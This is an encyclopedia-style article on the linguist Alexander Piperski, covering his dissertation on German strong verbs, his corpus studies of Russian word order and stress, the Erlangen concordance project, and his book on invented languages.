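# Alexander Piperski: linguist, linguistics olympiad organizer and science popularizer

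## Education, university posts and the dissertation on German verbs

Alexander Piperski (born 9 October 1989 in Moscow) is a linguist who studies Russian and German, mostly with quantitative methods. He taught at two Moscow universities until 2022 and has since worked in Sweden and Germany. He wrote a prize-winning popular book on invented languages such as Esperanto and Dothraki, and has helped run linguistics competitions for school students since 2008.

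Much of his research relies on corpora, which are large, searchable collections of texts. Corpus linguists study how people actually use a language through counts and examples from these texts. To find out whether Germans write *lieh* or *leihte* for "lent", for example, they look up how often each form occurs instead of relying on a grammar book or intuition. Piperski has taught both corpus linguistics and computational linguistics, a neighbouring field that builds programs to process human language for uses such as machine translation, spelling correction and search.

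### Education

Piperski studied Germanic philology at Lomonosov Moscow State University and graduated in 2010. In 2012 he finished German Literature in the European Middle Ages, a joint master's programme of the universities of Bremen, Palermo and Porto. *Dr. Alexander Piperski*, his profile page at the Russian State University for the Humanities (RSUH) in Moscow, gives both dates. He also began working at RSUH in 2012.

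He returned to Moscow State University for his doctorate, which he wrote under the Germanist Ekaterina Squires. Before the defence he also taught practical classes in Old High German there and in Gothic at the Moscow City Pedagogical University. Moscow State set the defence for 18 December 2014, and RSUH gives 2014 as the year he defended, but his short CV on the University of Birmingham's page *Reading Concordances in the 21st Century* dates the PhD to 2015. Both may be right, since a university can confer a degree some time after the defence. His formal degree is candidate of philological sciences, a Russian qualification that English-language CVs usually render as a PhD.

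### The dissertation on strong verbs

Piperski's dissertation, "Dynamics of the strong verb system in the history of German", is about a slow change that has run for over a thousand years. German has two main types of verb. A strong verb changes its vowel in the past tense, as in *laufen* "run", *lief* "ran". A weak verb adds a suffix, as in *kaufen* "buy", *kaufte* "bought". English has the same split in *sing, sang* and *walk, walked*. In *Динамика системы сильных глаголов в истории немецкого языка*, Piperski (2014) adds a second test, the last consonant of the past participle, which is *n* for strong verbs (*gelaufen*) and *t* for weak ones (*gekauft*). He kept the definitions short so that they would fit every period of the language. If he had also required weak verbs to keep their vowel, he could not have classified medieval verbs such as *küssen* "kiss", whose past tense was *kuste*.

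Strong verbs have fallen from 12% of all German verbs in the Old High German period, the earliest with written texts, to about 4% today. Many of them became weak. The past tense of *falten* "fold", for example, was *fialt* in Old High German, with a changed vowel, and is now *faltete*, with the weak suffix. The past tense of *walten* "rule" likewise changed from *wialt* to *waltete*.

Other verbs stayed strong. For *leihen* "lend", Piperski found 6,178 examples of the strong past *lieh* in DeReKo, the main reference corpus of modern German, against 16 of the weak *leihte*. Martin Luther once used a weak form of the verb, but all 25 past-tense forms and participles in a corpus of Early New High German are strong. Some strong verbs survived alongside related weak verbs with different meanings. Old High German had a strong verb meaning "go out" (of a fire) and a weak one, derived from it, meaning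 "put out". Their descendants sound alike but differ in prefix, so *erlöschen* "go out" is still strong and *löschen* "put out" is weak.

Earlier scholars had mostly listed such cases one by one, discussed the theory, or run statistics on less carefully sifted data. Piperski tried to combine all three approaches. According to the thesis abstract (2014), he took 275 verbs that were strong in Old High German, or could reasonably be counted as strong, and used corpora, dictionaries and grammars to establish the status of each in four periods. The totals are as follows.

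| Conjugation | Old High German | Middle High German | Early New High German | Modern German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 264 | 226 | 164 | 132 |
| Both types in use | 3 | 10 | 38 | 12 |
| Weak | 0 | 12 | 17 | 46 |
| Verbs still in the language | 267 | 248 | 219 | 190 |

The first column adds up to 267 rather than 275 because the oldest texts provide too little evidence for a few verbs. Exactly half of the 264 strong verbs are left. More of them dropped out of the language (77) than survive as weak verbs (46). New verbs and loanwords always join the weak type, so its share would grow even if no strong verb became weak.

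To explain why verbs move in this direction, Piperski draws on natural morphology, a theory that Wolfgang Dressler and other linguists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Its central idea is that some ways of building word forms are easier for speakers than others, and that languages tend to drift towards the easier ones. Strong verbs do worse than weak verbs on two of the six criteria that Piperski took from Dressler. The first is that meanings that belong together should be expressed next to each other. In *wir kauf-te-n* "we bought", the markers of tense and person stand side by side after the root, whereas in *wir halfen* "we helped" the vowel inside the root marks tense and the ending marks person. The second is that a unit should be easy to pick out, and in *halfen* the tense vowel splits the root into *h* and *lf*.

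This explains the direction of the change but not its mechanism. For the mechanism, Piperski adopted the view that speakers memorise the most frequent word forms and build the rest by rule. By the end of the Old High German period, the present tense had the same structure in both types of verb, so a speaker who knows *wir falten* "we fold" but has no past tense of the verb in memory can treat it like *wir kaufen* and produce *wir falteten*. If this is right, frequent verbs should resist the change best, as a statistical study by Carroll, Svare and Salmons had found in 2012. Chance resemblances also matter. *Triefen* "drip" probably lost its strong participle because it would have been identical to *getroffen*, the participle of *treffen* "meet".

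Piperski himself tested two further factors statistically. The first was group size. He sorted the verbs into 20 groups by vowel pattern, a finer division than the traditional seven classes, and asked whether verbs in large groups were more likely to keep their strong forms. The raw counts appear to fit this pattern, since the largest group fell from 44 verbs with strong forms to 25, while one middling group fell from ten to three and a small one from four to one. For the strong verbs as a whole, the link is statistically significant only in the step from Old to Middle High German. Later it holds only for the very large groups.

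The second factor is a vowel change within the present tense, as in *stehlen* "steal", *er stiehlt* "he steals", which marks a verb as strong even without its past forms. Between Old and Middle High German, 4 of 131 verbs in groups that could have this change moved towards the weak type (3%), against 14 of 112 in the other groups (12%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though it rests on only 18 verbs that moved. He found no such link in the later periods. A lack of cases can hardly explain this, since far more verbs wavered or changed type then.

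Piperski concluded that the old system had broken down by the end of the Middle High German period, around the fourteenth century. Until then a strong verb belonged to a pattern that helped to keep it strong. Afterwards most strong verbs were exceptions that speakers learned one by one, and their survival depended on their frequency and their resemblance to other words. He cites experiments that fit this conclusion, in which modern German speakers gave only weak forms to invented verbs such as *faben* and *rilken*. *Falten* and *walten* fit it as well. Both had the protective vowel change in the present tense, and their group kept all ten of its strong verbs into Middle High German and nine into the next period, but only three have strong forms today. He allows exceptions for the old first class, which includes *leihen*, and for verbs with a nasal consonant after the changing vowel, such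 as *singen* "sing" and *finden* "find".

The dissertation does not compare frequency and pattern in one model. Piperski relied on the earlier study for frequency, so the claim that frequency became the main factor is less well supported than the finding that the old patterns stopped mattering.

### Teaching in Moscow, 2012–2022

Piperski was an assistant professor at RSUH's Center for Computer Linguistics and held research posts in two other units of the university, including the Laboratory of Sociolinguistics. His courses at RSUH included corpus linguistics, computer translation, and introductions to language theory and computational linguistics.

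In the same years he worked at HSE University, also in Moscow. By February 2016 he was a research fellow in its laboratory for the study of linguistic conflict and contemporary communicative practices, which the linguist Maxim Krongauz headed. Two years later he still held that post and was also a lecturer at the School of Philology, according to HSE's *Alexander Piperski Gets Russian Academy of Sciences Medal* (2018).

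*Компьютерная лингвистика* ("Computational linguistics"; Piperski and Somin 2015) is a syllabus from the laboratory for a course Piperski planned with Anton Somin, a junior colleague there. The course was for third-year undergraduates and had 38 hours of lectures and 38 of seminars. The first part covers the use of computers in linguistics, above all corpora and statistics. The second covers applications of linguistics in computing: machine translation and its evaluation, the correction of typing errors, automatic parsing, the extraction of information from texts, and speech recognition. The course had no prerequisites; school mathematics was enough, and the two teachers promised to go over whatever students had forgotten.

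A later RSUH syllabus with the same title is more technical. It includes n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word from the few words before it. In one exercise, students train such models on the Russian National Corpus and compare how well they predict text. In another, they look for mistakes in grammatical labels, such as "Atlanta" tagged as a common noun. *Компьютерная лингвистика* (2025) lists Piperski as its compiler and as a member of the RSUH centre. This is weak evidence that he still works there, because his CV lists his Moscow teaching as ending in 2022, and a syllabus can keep its compiler's name long after he has stopped teaching the course.

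### Stockholm, Erlangen and the concordance project

Stockholm University's page *Alexander Piperski* lists him as a lecturer with courses in Russian language and linguistics in autumn 2023 and spring 2024, from a beginners' class to syntax. Since 2023 he has also been a postdoctoral researcher at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Germany, on a joint project with the University of Birmingham called Reading Concordances in the 21st Century.

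A concordance lists the places where a word occurs in a corpus, usually one per line, with a little context on either side. Reading down the lines, a linguist notices patterns, such as *eye* appearing next to *cream* and *test* but also next to *closed* and *fixed*. According to FAU, the project addressed a problem of method. Linguists have read concordances for decades without a settled procedure, and the software has changed little. The linguists Stephanie Evert and Michaela Mahlberg led the project from 1 March 2023 to 31 March 2026, with German and British public funding.

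Piperski worked on both the method and the software. At a workshop in 2024 he presented a talk by Mahlberg and Natalie Finlayson, who had examined 40 research papers from four fields and found that researchers worked with concordance lines in three ways, by selecting, ordering and grouping them. He and Levi Dietsch then demonstrated FlexiConc, the project's Python library, according to FAU's *Diversity and Innovation in Concordance Organization and Interpretation* (2024). FlexiConc carries out these operations and stores each step in an "analysis tree" so that other researchers can retrace it.

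In November 2024 he and his colleague Nathan Dykes explained the purpose to an audience in Erlangen, using the word *hands* in Dickens's novels as their example. They acknowledged that they were going against the trend, since many people would now paste a concordance into ChatGPT and ask for an analysis. In *The RC21 Project*, Dykes and Piperski wanted instead "a scientific procedure where every single individual step is clearly documented". Their team also uses neural networks, and they object only to answers that nobody can trace.

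*All eyes on eyes* (Dykes, Evert and colleagues, 2026), a worked example dated 9 March 2026 with Piperski among its four authors, starts from all 27,339 occurrences of *eyes* in the British National Corpus. Fiction and verse accounted for 74% of them, although fiction is only 18% of the corpus. The team set these aside and looked at four kinds of non-fiction. A small neural model turned each line into 384 numbers representing its meaning, and a standard algorithm sorted the lines of each text type into ten clusters of similar lines. FlexiConc then labelled each cluster with its most typical words. In newspapers, one cluster with the labels *bruises*, *swelling* and *strangle* contained lines about eye injuries, and another contained lines in which institutions have eyes, as when British Rail "has its eyes on" a building site.

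The team chose the number ten hoping it would give readable results, but a person still has to open each cluster and check that its label fits, which it sometimes doesn't. For example, the newspaper cluster around the phrase "all eyes are on" someone also included most headlines in which *eyes* is a verb, such as "Dodson eyes $100m future".

That post, from three weeks before the project's funding ended, is also the latest dated evidence of Piperski at Erlangen. An undated FAU page, *Alexander Piperski*, describes him as a research associate at Evert's chair, but the German department's list of the chair's staff does not include him. His position since April 2026 is unclear.

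## Corpus studies of Russian and German grammar

In his dissertation, Piperski traced one group of German verbs over a thousand years. His later corpus studies, usually written with a co-author, were mainly on Russian and often dealt with choices speakers make, such as whether to put the object first or which syllable of a verb to stress.

### Word order freezing

The Russian sentence *Мать любит дочь* (*Mat' lyubit doch'*) means "The mother loves the daughter", but its word forms don't show who loves whom. Unlike many Russian nouns, *mat'* and *doch'* each have the same form as subject and object, and the verb would look the same with either as its subject. The German *Die Mutter liebt die Tochter* is ambiguous in the same way, because the feminine article *die* is used for both subjects and objects. The ambiguity disappears if the child is a son. The mother is the one who loves in both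 *Die Mutter liebt den Sohn* and *Den Sohn liebt die Mutter*, and in both *Мать любит сына* and *Сына любит мать*.

The linguist Roman Jakobson claimed that in a language like Russian, speakers must put the subject before the object when the word forms do not distinguish them. Later linguists called this word order freezing. Similarly, languages with rich case endings, such as Russian, tend to have freer word order than languages with few, such as English. The usual explanation for this trade-off is that listeners need one signal of who does what, but not two. In *Corpus evidence for word order freezing in Russian and German* (2020), Berdicevskis and Piperski tested whether it also holds between the clauses of a single language. Earlier corpus studies had covered Dutch and Norwegian, where word order is already fairly rigid.

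For this they needed treebanks, which are corpora annotated for sentence structure. A treebank links each word to the word it depends on and labels its role, such as subject or object, so a program can find every clause that has both. They used Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that apply the same labels to many languages, which gave them 73,000 Russian sentences and 206,000 German ones. They kept clauses in which both subject and object were nouns, and in German only main clauses, because subordinate clauses nearly always have the verb at the end. That left 8,575 Russian and 53,373 German clauses.

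Hand-written rules then determined whether each clause showed the nouns' roles. The rules looked at the form of each noun and its article or adjective, and at whether the verb agreed with only one of the two nouns in number or, in the Russian past tense, in gender. In a check of 100 clauses per language, the rules were right in 99 Russian and 95 German cases. They classed 13% of the Russian clauses and 35% of the German ones as ambiguous. The table gives the share of each word order.

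| Word order | Russian, roles marked | Russian, ambiguous | German, roles marked | German, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 84.2% | 87.2% | 55.4% | 58.6% |
| Verb, subject, object | 0.6% | 0.4% | 35.4% | 33.5% |
| Object, verb, subject | 9.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| The other three orders | 6.2% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The second row is large in German because the verb comes second in main clauses. If an adverb such as *gestern* "yesterday" opens the clause, the subject has to follow the verb. Entropy measures how unpredictable the order is. It would be 0 if every clause had the same order and about 2.6 if all six orders were equally common.

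In both languages, then, ambiguous clauses have a slightly more predictable word order and use the basic order more often. To test whether chance could produce such differences, Berdicevskis and Piperski pooled each language's clauses and randomly split them 10,000 times into groups of the original sizes. Only 0.4% of the Russian splits and none of the German ones produced a difference in entropy as large as the real one.

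A second test allowed for the possibility that some verbs favour one order. The German effect remained significant, while the Russian one narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). The estimated freezing effect is larger in Russian, where ambiguity cuts the odds of the object coming first by about 44%, compared with 22% in German. But the Russian estimate is much less certain because it rests on some 1,100 ambiguous clauses, compared with nearly 19,000 for German. A pilot study had suggested that small Russian datasets would not show the effect at all. School students at the Sirius educational centre in Sochi carried out pilots for both languages.

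Jakobson's rule is too strong, since the object comes before the subject in 11% of the ambiguous Russian clauses. The authors looked for a common feature in these exceptions and found none. Listeners can usually identify the subject from the meaning. In *Die Zahlung wickelt die Deutsche Bank ab*, literally "the payment processes Deutsche Bank", German speakers would not take the payment for the subject, because banks process payments.

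The study leaves out several other influences on word order, including the length of the nouns, what the listener already knows, and animacy (whether a noun refers to a living being). Animacy matters most for Russian, where animate nouns nearly always have distinct subject and object forms, with exceptions such as *mat'* and *doch'*. Most of the ambiguous Russian clauses must therefore be about things, which could explain part of the difference found in Russian.

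### Stress in past-tense verbs

Russian stress can fall on any syllable, and ordinary spelling does not show it. Stress can distinguish words, as in *múka* "torment" and *muká* "flour", but some words have two stresses with no difference in meaning. "Cottage cheese" is *tvórog* or *tvoróg*, and "he sold" is *pródal* or *prodál*. In Old Russian the stress of this verb moved regularly, from *pródal* "he sold" to *prodalá* "she sold". Speakers have since been evening out the pattern in different directions. In *Inferring stress placement variability from a poetic corpus*, Piperski and Kukhto compare pronouncing dictionaries from 1983 and 2012. The earlier one lists the neuter form *prodaló* as not recommended, and the later one lists it as new but acceptable.

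Linguists usually explain such variation by region, age or education. But the same person may also use both forms, and Piperski and Anton Kukhto, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that rhythm then influences the choice. Speakers of many languages tend to alternate stressed and unstressed syllables. If Russians do so, they should prefer *pródal dáchu* "sold a country house" to *prodál dáchu*, which has two stressed syllables in a row. Before *portrét* "portrait", they should prefer *prodál*.

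Corpus data could not settle this, because the spoken part of the Russian National Corpus had only 14 usable examples of *prodal*, seven with each stress. So the two ran a pilot experiment, published in 2020. They asked 87 people in Moscow to read 18 sentences aloud and, as a distraction, put the words in brackets into the right case. Six of the sentences contained *prodal* or *obnyal* "he hugged", followed by an object with stress on its first or second syllable. The researchers dropped the answers of eleven people who guessed that the experiment was about stress.

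The remaining 76 said *pródal* 62% of the time before objects like *dáchu* and 48% before objects like *portrét*. For *obnyal* the figures were 51% and 37%. This gap was the same size, but it was based on half as many readings and was not significant by itself. The stress of the subject before the verb made no difference.

The best evidence comes from 17 people who stressed *prodal* one way in three sentences and the other way in the fourth. For 16 of them, the exception improved the rhythm. Chance would give about half, since the exception would have improved the rhythm in two of the four sentences. Kukhto and Piperski tested only two verbs, in one type of context and with speakers from one city, and people watch their pronunciation more when reading aloud than in conversation, but within these limits the effect of rhythm is hard to doubt.

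### How a metre shows the stress

Piperski and Kukhto used the 11-million-word poetry section of the Russian National Corpus to study the history of stress variation, since they could not run experiments with eighteenth-century speakers.

Classical Russian verse alternates strong and weak positions in a fixed pattern, and the stress of any word longer than one syllable has to fall on a strong position. Once the other lines of a poem have established its metre, a reader can use it to work out how a word was stressed. In 1841 Mikhail Lermontov began a line with *idut* "they go" in each of two poems. *The Demon* is iambic, with strong even syllables, so he must have read *Idut zvenya izdaleka* with the stress *idút*. *The Dispute* is trochaic, with strong odd syllables, so the stress in *Idut vse polki moguchi* has to be *ídut*. Stress is harder to determine in longer words, which can cover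 more than one strong position. *Izdaleka* "from afar" fills the last four syllables of the line from *The Demon*, two of them strong, and only someone who knows the word can tell that the stress is on the last.

Piperski and Kukhto respond to the objection that poets bend words to fit the metre by arguing that most odd-looking stresses are old ones. Alexander Pushkin's *varísh'* "you cook" and Ivan Krylov's *katít* "rolls" sound wrong today, but both match the Russian Academy's dictionary of 1789–1794. Forms that were missing from dictionaries and sounded unnatural to the two linguists, both native speakers, were "vanishingly rare", though they did not check every form systematically. They also found that the same words vary in different samples. *Vysoko* "high", for instance, is stressed in two different ways in the poetry of 1845, 1850 and 1855, which would be unexpected if poets moved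 stresses at random. This second argument is weaker, because poets could also share a stock of traditional variants.

### Stress variation over two centuries

The two authors chose 20 poets, from Mikhail Lomonosov (born 1711) to Sergey Gandlevsky (born 1952), and looked for word forms that the same poet used with different stresses. Depending on the poet, only 6% to 30% of the forms the computer search found really varied in stress. The rest were false hits, such as *gotóv* "ready" and *gótov* "of the Goths", which are different words with the same spelling, and the authors had to remove them by hand.

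Raw totals of variable forms are misleading, because a word has more chances to appear with both stresses in a longer text. Pushkin has 187 variable forms in about 182,000 words, and Wilhelm Küchelbecker has 10 in about 13,400. Dividing by length does not solve the problem, because the number of variable forms is not proportional to length. A random tenth of Nikolay Gumilev's poetry has only 2, while the whole has 61. Piperski and Kukhto therefore drew 10,000 words at random from each poet, counted the variable forms, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. On this measure, Pushkin (6.7) and Küchelbecker (6.9) are almost equal.

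The expected count can also be calculated directly. Suppose a form occurs *f*₁ times with one stress and *f*₂ times with the other in a corpus of *N* words. The chance that a sample of *S* words contains both is approximately

[1 − (1 − *f*₁/*N*)^*S*] × [1 − (1 − *f*₂/*N*)^*S*]

Lermontov uses *idút* 18 times and *ídut* twice in 125,883 words. A 10,000-word sample has a 76% chance of including the first and a 15% chance of including the second, so the chance of including both is about 11%. Adding up the chances of including both variants for all his variable forms gives the expected number of forms that show both in a sample.

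The eleven poets born before 1880 have averages between 5.1 and 8.9. Eight of the nine born later have averages between 2.2 and 4.6. The exception is Boris Poplavsky, an émigré in Paris, with 8.8. He deliberately played with stress and once put *áure* and *aúre*, two stresses of the word for "aura", side by side in one line. The authors date the decline from the middle of the nineteenth century. They also found it, though less clearly, when they grouped the poems by year instead of by poet.

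Piperski and Kukhto were more careful about what the decline means. Gumilev's preferred stresses agree with those in poetry from the decade of his birth for 24 of 28 words, which suggests that a poet can stand for a generation, but they admit that he might have matched other decades just as well. The sample also includes only one poet born after 1920. Above all, poetry may have changed while speech did not. The figures would fall in the same way if later poets stopped using old-fashioned variants for effect, or if editors and schools enforced a single norm. *Inferring stress placement (in)stability from a poetic corpus*, an earlier version with 12 poets, proposed a more stable official standard as a possible cause. The decline is well supported for poetry but is still a conjecture for speech, and in the experiment nearly half of the Moscow readers (35 of 76) still varied the stress of at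 least one verb.

### The vocabulary of poets

Piperski also wrote about poets in "Lexical diversity of Russian poets", a short 2023 book chapter that Stockholm University lists among his publications. Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text, and it is hard to compare between texts of different lengths. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, but this ratio falls as a text grows because the author repeats more words. In the stress data, for example, a tenth of Gumilev's poetry has 3,120 different word forms in 5,738 words, or 54%, while the whole has 17,245 in 57,390, or 30%.

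The corpora of Küchelbecker and Gandlevsky can be compared fairly because they differ in length by less than 4%. Gandlevsky's has 7,172 different word forms and Küchelbecker's has 5,924, about a sixth fewer. The singular and plural of a noun count as two forms, so these totals reflect grammar as well as vocabulary.

### Women's job titles and web corpora

In *Russian language and corpus diversity* (2020), Piperski criticized linguists for using too few corpora. He examined a sample of papers from 2019 and found that scholars of Russian, especially theoretical linguists, tended to ignore the large web corpora that language engineers knew well. He discussed several of these, including Araneum Russicum Maximum, which he used two years later with the Russian National Corpus in a study of feminitives, written with the linguists Tore Nesset and Svetlana Sokolova.

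Feminitives are nouns that name women by occupation or role. Russians argue about them a good deal, mostly about which forms people should use. From *advokat* "lawyer", speakers can form *advokatka*, *advokatsha* or *advokatessa* with a suffix, or the compound *zhenshchina-advokat*, literally "woman-lawyer". The three linguists studied which of these kinds of forms people actually use.

Forms with a suffix were more frequent than compounds, though the proportions have changed over time. The choice depends partly on the sound and structure of the base noun. A final *r*, for example, favours *-sha*, as in *inzhenersha* "woman engineer". Nouns with a suffix occur more with adjectives related to gender, as in "charming agent", while compounds with *zhenshchina* often follow the word for "first". The latter would make sense if writers choose the compound to emphasize that a woman holds the job.

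A noun ending in *-sha* could also mean the wife of a man in the profession. The authors kept such examples to trace the shift from "wife" to "professional". Their sample from the Russian National Corpus covered only ten common nouns, and they drew no conclusions about which suffix speakers now use most freely to coin new words.

### English texts since 2024

Piperski's work with the Erlangen team is about English and method, but part of the 2026 study of *eyes* touches on gender again. Among ten groups of similar lines from newspapers, Dykes and colleagues found two largely about women, with 28 and 68 lines, and one largely about men, with 129. One of the women's groups was mostly about emotion and the other about public image, as in a report that a princess's eyes looked bloodshot. The men's group mixed the two. Dykes and colleagues published their data and code so that others can repeat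 the analysis. According to FAU's *Reading Concordances in the 21st Century (RC21)*, FlexiConc is now also part of CLiC, a web application for studying literary fiction.

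## The 2017 book on constructed languages

In 2017 Piperski published *Конструирование языков: от эсперанто до дотракийского* ("Constructing Languages: From Esperanto to Dothraki"), a popular book about constructed languages, which are deliberately invented by a person or group. It came out with the publisher Alpina Non-Fiction and PostNauka, a popular-science project for which Piperski also lectured. The 224-page book describes about 30 languages and their makers. Each chapter opens with some linguistic theory and then goes through individual cases. Stockholm University's list of his publications dates the book to 2016, but HSE and the book's main reviewer both give 2017.

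### Why people invent languages

Piperski gives three reasons people invent languages: to pursue a logical ideal, to help people understand each other, and to give aesthetic pleasure to themselves or others. He also distinguishes a posteriori languages, which take words and grammar from existing languages, from a priori languages, which are made from scratch.

*Konštruovanie jazykov ako interlingvistický problém* (Košecký 2023), a long review article in Slovak, retells many of Piperski's examples. The English scholar John Wilkins, for instance, sought a logical ideal. In 1668 he divided all knowledge into 40 classes and gave each a two-letter syllable. *De* stands for the elements, and an added consonant specifies which one, so *Deb* is fire, *Ded* air, *Deg* water and *Dep* earth. Anyone who knows the scheme can tell from the start of a word what sort of thing it means.

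The sociologist James Cooke Brown presented Loglan in 1960. It has a logical grammar, but Brown took its vocabulary from eight large languages. He scored each new word by how much of the equivalent word in each language it contained. *Blanu* "blue" got a full score for English *blue* and German *blau*, two sevenths for Russian *goluboy* and zero for Japanese. Piperski points out that by this measure alone the best word would be *blulannilagalubojasulaokonbleublau*. Brown ruled out such words by allowing only five-letter words with a fixed pattern of consonants and vowels.

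Many of these projects draw on the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, the idea that a language influences how its speakers think. If it does, a better language might produce better thinking, but the inventors disagree about what "better" means. Sonja Lang's Toki Pona has about 120 words, and a speaker says 77 as *mute mute mute luka luka luka tu*, or three twenties, three fives and a two. John Quijada designed Ithkuil for maximum precision and gave it 96 grammatical cases. Piperski says nobody can tell which of the two would improve thought, because nobody has grown up speaking either. He adds that it isn't even clear what improving thought would mean, a remark that Košecký says "hits the mark".

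Other inventors gave up sounds. Charles Bliss wrote that in his native Austria-Hungary, twenty nations hated one another because they thought and spoke in different languages. In 1949 he published a system of picture signs in which an eye, water and a downward arrow together mean "cry".

Piperski also includes languages that most people would call natural. He describes modern standard German as an a posteriori auxiliary language that serves speakers of different dialects instead of different nations. Martin Luther based his Bible translation on the Saxon dialect but mixed in forms from others, which is why Germans say *Brücke* "bridge" with an *ü*, although the southern city is called Innsbruck. Modern Hebrew is a more drastic case. The Hebrew Bible contains about 8,000 different words and the modern language over 100,000, many of them deliberately coined since the 1880s.

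The three motives leave out the secret languages of closed communities, which Petrov (2024) includes in *Constructed Languages*, a survey of why people invent languages. Piperski's earliest example, the *Lingua ignota* of the twelfth-century abbess Hildegard of Bingen, seems to be one of these. Hildegard made up about 1,000 words and an alphabet but no grammar. Piperski classes it as a philosophical language, while Košecký thinks it was a secret language for private religious use.

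### Solresol, Esperanto and Dothraki

The word for "cat" is *faresimi* in Solresol, *kato* in Esperanto and *keli* in Dothraki, and each shows how its language came about.

The French musician François Sudre built every word of Solresol from the names of the seven musical notes. For example, *faresimi* (fa, re, si, mi) means "cat" and *solmisire* means "teacher". Sudre believed that the notes formed an alphabet that all peoples could understand, according to the Italian writer Umberto Eco in *The Last Flowering of Philosophic Languages, 2*. People may recognise the notes, but the notes don't suggest what a word means, so learners have to memorise every word.

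Words of up to five syllables give 7 + 7² + 7³ + 7⁴ + 7⁵ = 19,607 possibilities. That is enough for a large dictionary, but 16,807 of them have five syllables and only 56 have one or two. Elsewhere in the book, Piperski explains the general principle that a language with eight consonants needs longer words than one with sixty, just as the number 91,089 takes five digits in decimal notation and 17 in binary.

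L. L. Zamenhof, who published Esperanto in 1887, wanted a language that people could learn quickly and use at once with foreigners. He therefore chose roots that educated people already knew, such as *kato* "cat", which looks familiar to speakers of many European languages. The grammar consists largely of endings with one meaning each. In *domojn* "houses", *-o* marks a noun, *-j* the plural and *-n* the object. Verbs end in *-is* in the past, *-as* in the present and *-os* in the future.

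Zamenhof saved learners still more work with his system of word formation. "Hospital" is *malsanulejo*, which breaks down into *mal-* "opposite", *san-* "healthy", *-ul-* "person", *-ej-* "place" and the noun ending. Affixes can also combine without an ordinary root, as in *aĉulo* "ugly person", from *-aĉ-*, which expresses ugliness, and *-ul-*.

The German linguist August Leskien criticised Esperanto early on. He found the sounds *ĝ* and *ĵ* hard for Germans, and he objected to *patrino* "mother", which Zamenhof had formed from *patro* "father". He also noticed that the suffix *-er-*, which denotes a part of a whole (*ĉeno* "chain", *ĉenero* "link"), looks the same as the end of roots such as *river-* "river". Piperski reports these faults and adds that Esperanto has nevertheless acquired a large international community with its own literature. When reformers offered an improved version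 called Ido in 1907, only 3 to 4% of Esperantists switched. Evidently, the number of people they could use the language with mattered more to them than the quality of its grammar.

Salon's *Game of Thrones wouldn't be the same without him* (2015) explains that George R. R. Martin's novels contained only scraps of Dothraki, the language of a nation of horsemen, and that HBO hired David Peterson to turn them into a living language for the series *Game of Thrones*. Peterson did not need any users for the language. According to The New Republic, Peterson, who has a master's degree in linguistics, coined the word *keli* in honour of his own cat.

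Some of the grammar is simple, such as the plural of *dothrak* "rider", which is *dothraki*. But Dothraki nouns are either animate or inanimate, and a learner has to look up which. *Ave* "father" and *rizh* "son" are animate, as one would expect, but so, in Košecký's summary, is *qora* "hand", because it is a part of the body that moves. Zamenhof would have counted this as a needless difficulty, but it helps a fictional language resemble natural ones, which are full of such difficulties. Learners of German, for example, have to memorise that the word for "spoon" is masculine and the word for "fork" is feminine.

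J. R. R. Tolkien invented a history for his Elvish languages. In Sindarin, an old plural ending *-i* has mostly disappeared, but its effect on the vowels remains, as in *brannon* "lord" and *brennyn* "lords", much like English *foot* and *feet*. Marc Okrand wanted Klingon, the language of the aliens in *Star Trek*, to be as unlike human languages as possible, so he put the object first and the subject last. The sentence *puq legh yaS*, word for word "child sees officer", means "the officer sees the child". This is the basic order in only 11 of the 1,377 languages in the sample Piperski cites.

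### The case against a perfect language

Piperski returned to the subject in 2020, in a conversation with the lawyer Alexander Mazalov. The Repnoe school, an adult-education project in Voronezh, published the conversation for its tenth anniversary. Much of it was about whether a language can be perfect, though the two also talked about dialects and persuasive machines.

Mazalov first asked whether people might one day speak a language as far above ours as ours is above that of the Neanderthals. Piperski thought they would not. He argued that the earliest language must have been primitive, useful for little beyond warnings and talk about food, but that written records from the last 4,000 years show no growth in what languages can express. Nineteenth-century scholars even ranked Sanskrit, Greek and Latin above all other languages, until it became clear that others can serve the same purposes.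 He concluded that languages reached a plateau long ago and have since changed only within its limits.

Mazalov then suggested a language with no structure for making false statements. Piperski was sceptical of this and of perfect languages in general. He said their designers usually put one property first and forget the others, whereas human language is a product of evolution that balances many interests. Someone who wants a perfectly regular grammar, for example, forgets that a language has to be redundant.

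Redundancy means giving the listener more information than necessary, so that the message survives if part of it gets lost. Wilkins's words for the elements lack it. A listener who misses the last consonant of *Deb* doesn't know whether the speaker means fire, air, water or earth, which are likely to come up in the same conversation. But a regular grammar can be redundant too. Esperanto marks the plural on both words in *novaj domoj* "new houses", while the makers of Ido dropped the first marker and wrote *nova domi*. Both versions are regular, so Piperski's example fits some projects better than others.

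Piperski predicted that speakers of a language without lies would soon kill each other. When he is annoyed with someone, he says "Excuse me, could you please…". Saying "Get out of here, idiot" would be more honest, but communication would go much worse. He called lying an outstanding achievement of the human intellect, one that some scholars list among the differences between human language and animal communication. The same ability to describe events that never happened also lets people write fiction.

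Of these examples, a ban on false statements would eliminate only the polite untruth, such as praise for a bad dinner, and even then a guest could say nothing. "Could you please move?" is a request, which is neither true nor false. A novelist does not deceive anyone, and a language could have a special verb form for made-up stories. Piperski also argued that people would not have evolved the ability to hide their feelings if they did not need it. This is his weakest point, because lying could have spread by benefiting liars at the expense of everyone else.

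A simpler objection to Mazalov's language, which Piperski did not raise, is that the truth of a sentence usually depends on the world and not on its grammar. "The cup is on the table" becomes false when someone takes the cup away, so no grammar could allow the sentence only when it is true. Piperski's general point, that improving one property of a language tends to damage others, does not depend on the example of lying, and the languages in his book support it. Sudre used very few syllables, so his words were long, and Quijada made Ithkuil so precise that it is extremely hard to learn.

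### A neutral language and the cost of English

Piperski had more sympathy for the wish for a universal language, because such a language would be neutral. He told Mazalov that some people learn English effortlessly in childhood, while others have to study it painfully and still never reach the same level. He had made the same complaint in the book, warning that this inequality could lead to conflict and resentment. Latin had been a fairer choice in medieval western Europe, since it was nobody's native language. In the book he concluded that only an auxiliary language could put everyone on an equal footing.

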